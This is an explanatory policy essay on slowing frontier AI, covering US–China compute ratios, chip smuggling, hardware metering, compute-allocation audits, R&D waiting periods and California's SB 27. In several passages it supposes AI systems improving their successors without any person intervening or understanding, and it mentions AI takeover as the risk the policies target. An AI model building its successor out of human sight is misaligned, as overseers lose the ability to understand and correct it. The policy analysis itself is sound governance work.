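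Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, gives lower national ratios, of 6 or 7 to 1. Part of the difference is probably that the two estimates count different things. Parrack compares the AI compute of two countries. Rhodium Group divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia therefore reduce the ratio, and chips that an American company keeps abroad don't raise it. For example, if the United States had 90 units and China had 10, the ratio would be 9, but if Chinese companies rented 4 more units abroad, it would fall to 6.4. RAND gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gets a ratio of about 10 by adding up the processing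 power on each side.

Rhodium Group uses its measure to compare two policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and then falls. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licenses for selling H200 chips to China. This raises the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. The outcome by 2030 depends on how many chips China can make.

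| Ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2030 | China's chip production stays weak | China's chip production expands |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

China's factories therefore matter as much as American policy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and others argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If they are right, the realistic choice might be between the top left and bottom right of the table, which are both 5. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027. That lead would matter a lot if AI systems start building their successors around then, but much less if progress stays gradual. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two policies.

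Chinese production may not expand so quickly. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye think export controls restrict the company's most important ways of growing and make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues, however, that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained domestic investment.

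Smuggling is a more immediate problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so this would be equivalent to about a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The figure undermines the claim that compute is easy to detect and withhold. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering to research, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble for chips they didn't need. The Commerce Department responded in November by blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

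### Copying what other people's chips discovered

Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than we would expect if chips set the pace of research. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. Parrack puts the United States a few months ahead in R&D, a small lead given the large difference in hardware.

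Copying may explain much of this. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate the capabilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, people and data from those they derive from the United States through means such as espionage, smuggled chips and distillation, which is training on the answers of American models. Of these, tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation especially important because it may contribute a great deal and looks relatively fixable.

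Chips still matter after an algorithm is stolen. If a Chinese lab steals every method an American lab has, their algorithms become equally efficient, but the American lab can still train with 3.5 times as much hardware. Theft does, however, spare the Chinese lab the experiments that led to the methods, and frontier developers use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A government that restricts chips can therefore limit what a rival does with a stolen idea, but it can't make the rival repeat the research. For that reason, Parrack calls the American research lead "functionally illusory" unless labs improve their security, and he doubts they can withstand a determined state without help.

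Distillation weakens the case in a different way, because stopping it requires monitoring users rather than controlling chips. The answers that a Chinese company collects come from chips that an American company controls, so the American company could in principle refuse to provide them. But it would first have to pick out the suspicious accounts among its ordinary customers. In a post about how the world might look in 2028, Anthropic calls for both tighter export controls and action against distillation, and it would benefit commercially from both.

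*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Limits on the compute used for American research would therefore also slow Chinese progress, to the extent that it depends on American progress.

### Controls built into the chips

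The chips themselves might help to enforce rules against smuggling and hidden use. One proposal is a location check, in which a trusted server sends a chip a random number and the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make it look closer without extracting the key.

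Checking a chip's location would help mainly against smuggling. A chip in a Malaysian data center would pass the check even if its user were in Beijing. The check needs a protected key in every chip and trusted servers in known places, which should be easier to engineer than counting what the chip does. Even so, in 2024 Sastry and colleagues described enforcement through hardware in general as "highly speculative." They also discussed simpler ways to track chips, such as an international registry that records each sale and inspections to confirm that buyers still have the chips.

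Metering would count the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could check a developer's reports or stop the chip once it had used up its allowance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip could each hold part of the allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but each would be physically exposed to tampering.
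- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that goes in and out. It would be easier to protect, though nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
- Existing performance counters, which the H100 already has, would be the cheapest option. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably interfere with them.

The paper rates metering as still requiring research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for chip companies to develop the technology and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. If work had begun when the paper came out in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, after the period that Rhodium Group's scenarios cover. The chip industry may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder for governments to make every manufacturer install meters.

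Other tools are available now. Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with up to 95 percent accuracy in tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a customer splits a job among several cloud companies.

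None of these tools is well suited to controlling research. A meter counts operations without recording their purpose. Sastry and colleagues also suggest limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would obstruct a large training run but not small experiments. Software that looks for training would miss AI agents that do research, because an agent that reads papers and writes code runs on a finished model, much as a customer's chatbot does. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Officials can find a data center in satellite images, but they need the operator's cooperation to learn what its chips are doing.

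For now, the best information about what compute is used for comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its agents. The paper gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside.

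## The case for capping the computing power companies spend on research

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants the law to limit what companies do with the chips they already have, whereas export controls restrict who may have chips. Its researchers expect AI systems to take over most AI research soon, perhaps in 2027, and want to slow that process so that people have time to make it safe. They call this "pacing," after an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in the summer of 2026.

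A cap on research computing power would also cover the many experiments that training thresholds miss. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that if a law only delayed large training runs, researchers would keep using these experiments to find better methods. The company would build up a stock of unused improvements, which Lifland calls a software overhang. It could apply them all at once when officials let it train, or someone could steal them first.

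### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Lifland and colleagues published the first version of the proposal in August 2026. It set minimum shares of compute for everything except capabilities R&D. A frontier company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. It could also donate the safety compute to nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for training, experiments and AI agents that do research. Third-party auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares.

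An even simpler rule would set the customer share at 100 percent, which amounts to a pause. Lifland and colleagues would use it only as a stopgap. They think the US government could already, with little preparation, make companies slow down, although a new agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

The customer minimum is commercially attractive because these companies earn revenue by serving customers. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to running its finished models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says this suggestion got people excited about limits on research inputs, though he adds that cynics might think Meta has less research to lose. But the minimum slows research only if serving customers doesn't improve the next model. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have companies agree not to train on customer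 data or buy AI-generated data from outside sources.

The safety minimum depends on what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect a regulator to find this very hard to judge, since most research will probably mix safety with capabilities and the company will always know more about it than the regulator does. They propose that companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make models more capable would then be spending its own compute on results its competitors could also use, so it would have little reason to do it. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

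Requiring companies to publish experiments in full would make some safety research less useful, though. Some safety experiments are most useful on a company's best models and current production code, which the company would keep out of anything it had to publish in full. Lifland and colleagues would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish their results and code, except for approved omissions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. If this produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities, the government could raise the minimum to 25 percent.

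### How a company would account for its compute

By November the group was concentrating on how to tell what a company's chips were doing. Dean and Larsen describe a procedure called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), in which a company works out how it used its compute, publishes the result and lets an outside auditor check it. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down, including plans that don't mention compute, needs something like this, because a company's promise not to do something is worth little if nobody can account for all its chips.

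The procedure starts with a log of every job the company runs. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also points to the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started the job. When a customer uses a model, the log records which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether any of the exchange is used for training. The log leaves out the conversation itself if the customer has arranged for the company to keep no record.

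The company then converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100s and implies a rating of about 0.66 for Amazon's Trainium2. Suppose a company uses 100,000 GB200s for research and 100,000 Trainium2s for customers. Research uses half of its chips but 79 percent of its compute. Measures other than peak speed would give different results, since a chip's actual speed depends on the job. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

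Next, people and AI software sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Generating and filtering training data counts too.

The company also estimates how much compute is idle because machines are in reserve, out of service or newly delivered. It then publishes the whole breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

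The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities R&D, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category should have been counted as capabilities R&D, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

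Finally, the auditor has to verify that the jobs in the log are what the company says they are, and that the company has no compute outside the log. The second task is hard because it isn't always clear which compute belongs to a company. Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers may equal up to 25 percent of OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute and used 64 for research, counting another 25 units at Microsoft would lower its research share from 64 to 51 percent, even if its research stayed the same. Epoch AI also could not cleanly separate Google DeepMind's frontier AI work from its work supporting Google's other businesses.

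No accepted accounting standard settles how to count the computing power a company spends on research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one openly available set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies. A law capping this computing power would need to include its own counting rules, or each company would choose the rules that suited it.

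### From 64 percent to 19

Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with two invented disclosures, one for a company that does nothing to slow down and one for a company that shifts compute away from capabilities R&D.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
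| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column looks roughly realistic. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The example's customer share is lower than that figure might suggest, but its safety share fits well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute during one week. In the example, all R&D outside capabilities takes 4 of the 68 R&D points, which is also about 6 percent.

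Under the second column, such a company would keep all its chips and have far more of them available for paying customers, but its capabilities researchers would lose 70 percent of their compute. If research speed scales roughly with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, they would work a little over half as fast as before.

### Why the delay is only about a year

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

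January 2027 is also too soon for a legislature to act. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026 that includes a research cap, would take effect on April 1 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). A cap could start in January only if companies adopted it voluntarily.

In its August modeling, the group applied the 70 and 25 percent minimums once AI could fully automate software engineering. It allocated the remaining 5 percent to capabilities R&D, then added another 5 percent to represent useful discoveries that leak out of safety research. Assuming a larger leak would have shortened the estimated delay.

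A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute also allows more research compute as the company adds chips. The group's model of AI takeoff assumes that compute multiplies by about 2.8 each year. If a company growing at that rate cut capabilities R&D from 64 to 15 percent of its compute in January 2027, its researchers would have as many chips as before by about June 2028, though still fewer than without the cap. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would become more restrictive each year, but better algorithms would weaken it too.

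The forecast without a cap is very uncertain. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model and predicted that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. The main change was to assume that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising research result will have real value. Restoring the group's assumption about this one uncertain parameter moved the date 20 months earlier, to June 2027. That shift is longer than the delay Dean and Larsen expect from the cap. A year's delay is a reasonable illustration of what the policy might achieve, but the estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

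Even if the estimate is right, Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover." They would use the year to negotiate a more durable arrangement, preferably an international one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and expects the work to require a slowdown of many years.

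The United States probably can't slow AI development for long by itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. They concluded that domestic measures could provide a year or so at most, while an international agreement might provide years or even decades. The strongest argument for a national cap is therefore that it would allow time to reach such an agreement, which doesn't yet exist, and produce working methods for verifying it.

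A constant percentage cap also adds most of its extra time in the earlier stages, whereas Lifland and colleagues would most like to slow the later ones, when the systems are more dangerous and could also do more useful safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect later.

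Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, about whether extra safety compute needs to come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe, within limits on how much service it can take from customers and how long it can delay any capability. When the risk at full speed was 75 percent, taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, lowered it to 51 percent. When the risk at full speed was 25 percent, the same approach lowered it to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

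If that were true of real companies, a minimum for safety research would provide most of the benefit, and a cap on capabilities R&D would add little. But Gan's regulator can't choose the many years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary, because the model has a deadline for every capability. The probabilities also follow from assumptions about how much additional compute improves safety. Gan's result is a good reason to try a safety minimum first, but a much weaker reason to reject a long slowdown.

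### Telling capabilities research from other work

A cap works only if someone can tell which jobs fall under it. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work that meets three conditions: restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, this should hold even when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meets all three.

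They exclude some activities anyway, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and so that outside access to models spreads power and information more widely. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let important capabilities research escape the cap. They would consider dropping the exclusions for narrow safety research or narrow product development if those prove too hard to judge.

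This caution could hold back some safety research. Work on getting a model to notice and report its own mistakes, for example, could make the model safer to leave unsupervised and also better at programming. Dean and Larsen's test would count that work as capabilities R&D, so it would have to compete for the same 15 percent as the next big training run. A company under commercial pressure might well cut the safety work first. The August proposal handles this better because it would let a company use its safety compute for mixed research as long as the company publishes the results.

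Lifland and colleagues also suggest an alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that a project really was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using its discoveries in frontier models. If safety research produced large gains in capability, the government could change the minimum. The estimate would be difficult, but this approach seems more honest than expecting auditors to sort every project into one of two categories.

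Product work complicates a cap on research compute because efficiency gains can carry over to research. If engineers find a way to answer customers' questions with half as many chips, the same method could let the company run twice as many AI researchers on its research chips. Lifland and colleagues accept that human engineers would continue to find such improvements even during a complete pause. A regulator could count this work as capabilities R&D, but many of the improvements probably take so little compute to find that a percentage cap would hardly affect them.

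Customer service becomes part of research when a company trains on what customers do. Under the August proposal, companies would have agreed to stop this. The November scheme instead counts the compute for those exchanges as capabilities work, which in the example raises the capabilities share from 64 to 66 percent. That is a sensible way to account for compute but a poor measure of what the company learns. Researchers could learn far more from a few exchanges in which a model failed at a real task than their 2 percent of the compute suggests. The August rule is safer on this point, provided auditors can enforce it.

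Dean and Larsen say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large gains in capability from compute outside the cap. This is a fair reply to complaints about individual projects, since a cap can still work despite many small mistakes. But the regulator still needs to know which kinds of work produce large gains, and a company may know that long before any outsider does.

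Measuring models' capabilities could help officials check whether the cap is working. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure companies' internal models as well as released ones and adjust the required shares accordingly. If models kept improving as fast as before, officials would have reason to suspect that the cap was too high or the definition of research too narrow, even if they could not yet tell which.

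### Whether anyone could trust the numbers

Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but says they seem "fairly easy to game." He would combine them with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.

Dean and Larsen share some of this concern. Executives might lie, or employees might hide things from them. Even without deliberate deception, staff who know that a certain percentage has to come down may start to describe their work in whatever way lowers it. Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. A company could start by including them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later put them in its financial filings or in reports under a dedicated law. A chief executive who might be liable for a false figure would have a personal reason to check it.

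They concede that their basic procedure can't reliably verify a slowdown if companies are determined to get around it. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent, even under significant pressure. If this means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities R&D might really be using 21 percent. That would be 40 percent more than the cap allowed but only a third of the 64 percent in the example without a slowdown, so the error would weaken the policy but not defeat it.

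The alternatives also have weaknesses. In August, Lifland and colleagues said the ideal rule would limit each company's overall risk, as judged by outside assessors. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on a similar scheme, in which companies have to convince auditors that a model is safe, because nobody yet knows how to make that case well for a dangerously capable model. Compute shares are cruder, but the same percentage can apply to every company. Lifland and colleagues note that this makes it harder for a government to single out a company it dislikes, a serious consideration after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June.

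The 6 percent figure comes from reasoning about how an audit would work, so someone needs to try an audit at a real company. The evaluators Anthropic plans to let in could test how closely an outsider can reproduce a company's account of its compute.

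## The case for waiting periods, and California's SB 27

Under a waiting period, a company that had trained a new model could test it, sell it and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to help develop better models for some weeks or months. This could restrict research that a compute cap would hardly affect. For example, a new model might find a more efficient training method in an hour on a few chips. That would use a negligible share of the company's compute, but a waiting period would still forbid using the model this way.

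The rule wouldn't affect what researchers work out by themselves or with older models, so how much it slows research depends on how much of the research the newest model does.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei gave the idea its most prominent support on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which followed a September essay. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. If a release, a training run or internal use posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block it, but only through a defined administrative process. The Commerce Department followed no such process when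 it sent its letter to Anthropic in June.

The waiting period is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a broad range of activities. At one end are routine jobs that AI companies have used models for over many years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model might build its successor without any person intervening or understanding what happened. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen. The law therefore has to draw a line somewhere in between, which is hard to do with a list of tasks because the same coding agent can do both trivial and important work.

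In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could later extend the period substantially. The wait would apply only to work on capabilities, so the company could use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Outside testers would have two or three months to look for flaws before the model could pass them on to its successor.

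The phrase "significantly greater" could let a company improve its model through many small updates and argue that none was significant, even if together they made a large difference. The rule also requires someone to separate capabilities work from safety work, which is as difficult here as under a compute cap.

Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't be built safely. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would have American companies resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race,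 and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Despite this disagreement, Lifland calls waiting periods promising and mainly wants them longer. Amodei would rather control the overall pace by blocking models that reach certain capability levels before safety and security have caught up. Lifland thinks compute caps would work better.

### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. He adds that no incident prompted the decision.

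Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modeling suggests that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks in a commercial race while its research continues.

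By the same modeling, the shorter 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months.

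These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If the estimates are right, each day of waiting delays the second milestone by a little under two days. If that proportion held for longer waits, which is far from certain, a wait of about seven months would delay the milestone by a year.

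The later milestone moves further because a fixed wait slows research by a larger proportion as research speeds up. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop and can't begin without help from the one before. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle by roughly 40 percent, to about eight and a half months. If automation shortened the cycle, the same wait would make a one-month cycle three and a half times as long and a one-week cycle almost twelve times as long. A real wait would slow research less than this, since people and older models would keep working. A compute cap slows short and long cycles by roughly the same proportion, so it doesn't tend to become stricter as research speeds up.

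A company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI standards, blamed this pressure for the industry's neglect of basic precautions. "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind," he said at a press conference reported in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. He was supporting a bill that would require all the largest companies to wait.

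### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill combines a waiting period with a cap on research compute, and Becker presents it in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* as the first of its kind. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring it.

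The most detailed analysis comes from Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill and would like it to pass. Their support makes their long list of the bill's weaknesses more credible.

The main duties apply to a "very large frontier developer," meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them.

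| Provision | What it would do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | Limit the share of compute a developer may use for frontier R&D, including training, experiments and AI agents | April 1, 2027 |
| Waiting period | Keep a developer from using a new or changed frontier model in its R&D for a set time | April 1, 2027 |
| Powers for the state's Office of Emergency Services | Let the office limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety | July 2027 |
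| Independent verification | Have outsiders check the developers' reports | October 1, 2028 |

During the waiting period, a developer could continue to train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use its outputs to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

The period begins again whenever the developer changes the model's weights, even slightly, which closes the gap in Amodei's version. Under a 60-day rule, a company that updated its model every week could never use the current version for research. It would have to hold a frozen copy for 60 days before giving it to its researchers, and by then customers would be using a version eight updates newer.

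Developers would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" describing the capabilities of their frontier models and how they divide their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers. The reports would include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to contribute only a little to the bill's effect, beyond helping to check compliance. But employees may notice that a new model has doubled their output well before an outsider could tell from the compute figures.

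The Office of Emergency Services already receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53, and SB 27 would give it far more power. The office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as potentially allowing absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before acting.

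The bill still leaves its most important numbers blank: the cap percentage, the length of the waiting period, and the share of revenue used to calculate the largest fines. The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, so a cap of 60 percent would barely affect it, while a cap of 15 percent would take away more than three quarters of its research compute. Until legislators fill in these numbers, nobody can say how much SB 27 would slow research, though Lifland and colleagues think a delay of about a year is possible if they are "quite optimistic" about it.

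Penalties would be civil, and only the attorney general could enforce them. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of its global annual revenue if that is more. The bill leaves that percentage blank. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would add only 2 percent to that spending. Whether a company could treat the fine as a cost of doing business will depend largely on the percentage.

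### Models below the line

Lifland and colleagues' main objection is that both mechanisms exempt models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. A company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately, while its larger models were still in their waiting periods.

They think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for a new model of this size to beat the older, larger models available to researchers after a wait of several months. That depends on how large the older models are. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much training compute as the exemption allows. At the fastest published rate of progress, a 60-fold gain in efficiency each year, a new small model would match a Grok-sized one about eleven and a half months older. At the slowest, a threefold gain, the larger model would have to be three and a half years older. The claim therefore looks too strong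 for a wait of 60 to 90 days, unless progress is now faster than the published range or companies do their research with models much smaller than Grok 4.

The exemption is a problem even if the small model isn't the best available. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today to do most of a researcher's job. Once methods are 50 times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model at the exemption's limit without waiting. The law would still delay newer and larger models, but an automated research team could work without interruption. If AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, this will happen sooner.

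The exemption could also weaken the compute cap. If research on models below the line doesn't count toward the cap, a company could do a lot of its experimental work outside the cap. The company might also avoid the law's main duties, because only R&D spending on models above the line counts toward the $1 billion test.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would be simple, but companies would then have to wait after every update to even a small program that filters spam out of training data, the kind of use of AI that Amodei considers unremarkable. A better fix might be to apply the waiting period to any general-purpose model that a covered company uses in its research, regardless of training compute, and exempt tools that do a single narrow job. The $1 billion test should also count all of a company's spending on AI research. Otherwise a company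 could still avoid the waiting period by moving its spending to smaller models.

### Late checks, flexible counting and outside researchers

Independent verification of the reports would begin 18 months after the cap and the waiting period. Until then, the Office of Emergency Services would have no power to conduct its own audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by May 2027, and the other members of the group who analyzed the bill expect it later that year. If they are right, the outside checks would start more than a year after the events they were meant to influence.

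A waiting period may also be hard to check. An engineer who asks a new model for advice on a training problem leaves much less evidence than a team that runs thousands of chips for a month. A log like the one Dean and Larsen propose would help by recording which AI agent started each research job. But it might miss an idea that an employee got from talking with the model and then tested by hand. Lifland and colleagues support the bill's definition of the waiting period but consider it somewhat vague and think it may need more detail before a court could enforce it.

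SB 27 measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company has 100 identical chips, with 30 doing research at 25 percent of peak speed and the other 70 doing other work at 40 percent. Research takes 30 percent of the company's compute if it counts the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed, but only 21 percent if it counts the operations they actually performed. The company would therefore violate a 25 percent cap under the first method but not the second.

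Companies could also assign jobs to whichever chips made the research share look smallest. Lifland and colleagues point out that this would be easy to abuse and also unfair, because a developer with many kinds of chips would have more options than one with few. A common counting method written into the law would remove most of this freedom.

Outside firms are another problem. A frontier developer may sell a new model from the first day, so a startup could use it for AI research while the developer's own researchers were waiting. The computing power would count as customer service, so it wouldn't use up the developer's research allowance. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer, which could hire or buy the startup.

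The ban on using what a model generates might prevent some of this. But the developer could reply that the startup's employees made the discovery, which an investigator would have trouble disproving. A rule that kept developers from acquiring such research until the waiting period ended would be clearer. It would not stop the startup from publishing the method for everyone to use.

### Cost and competition

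Even if companies didn't have to delay a product, their researchers would have to work with older tools than their customers use, and the companies would need accounting systems that could produce a public report every month. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still undetermined.

A waiting period still costs a developer less than a delayed release, because the developer can sell the model while it waits. The compute cap is a heavier burden on a company that wants to use most of its chips for research. It also lets companies with more chips do more research. At 15 percent, OpenAI could have used about 261,000 of the H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI only about 92,000. A percentage cap would therefore preserve the largest company's advantage and give every company a reason to buy more chips. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites,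 supports other parts of SB 27 but has doubts about fractional compute caps.

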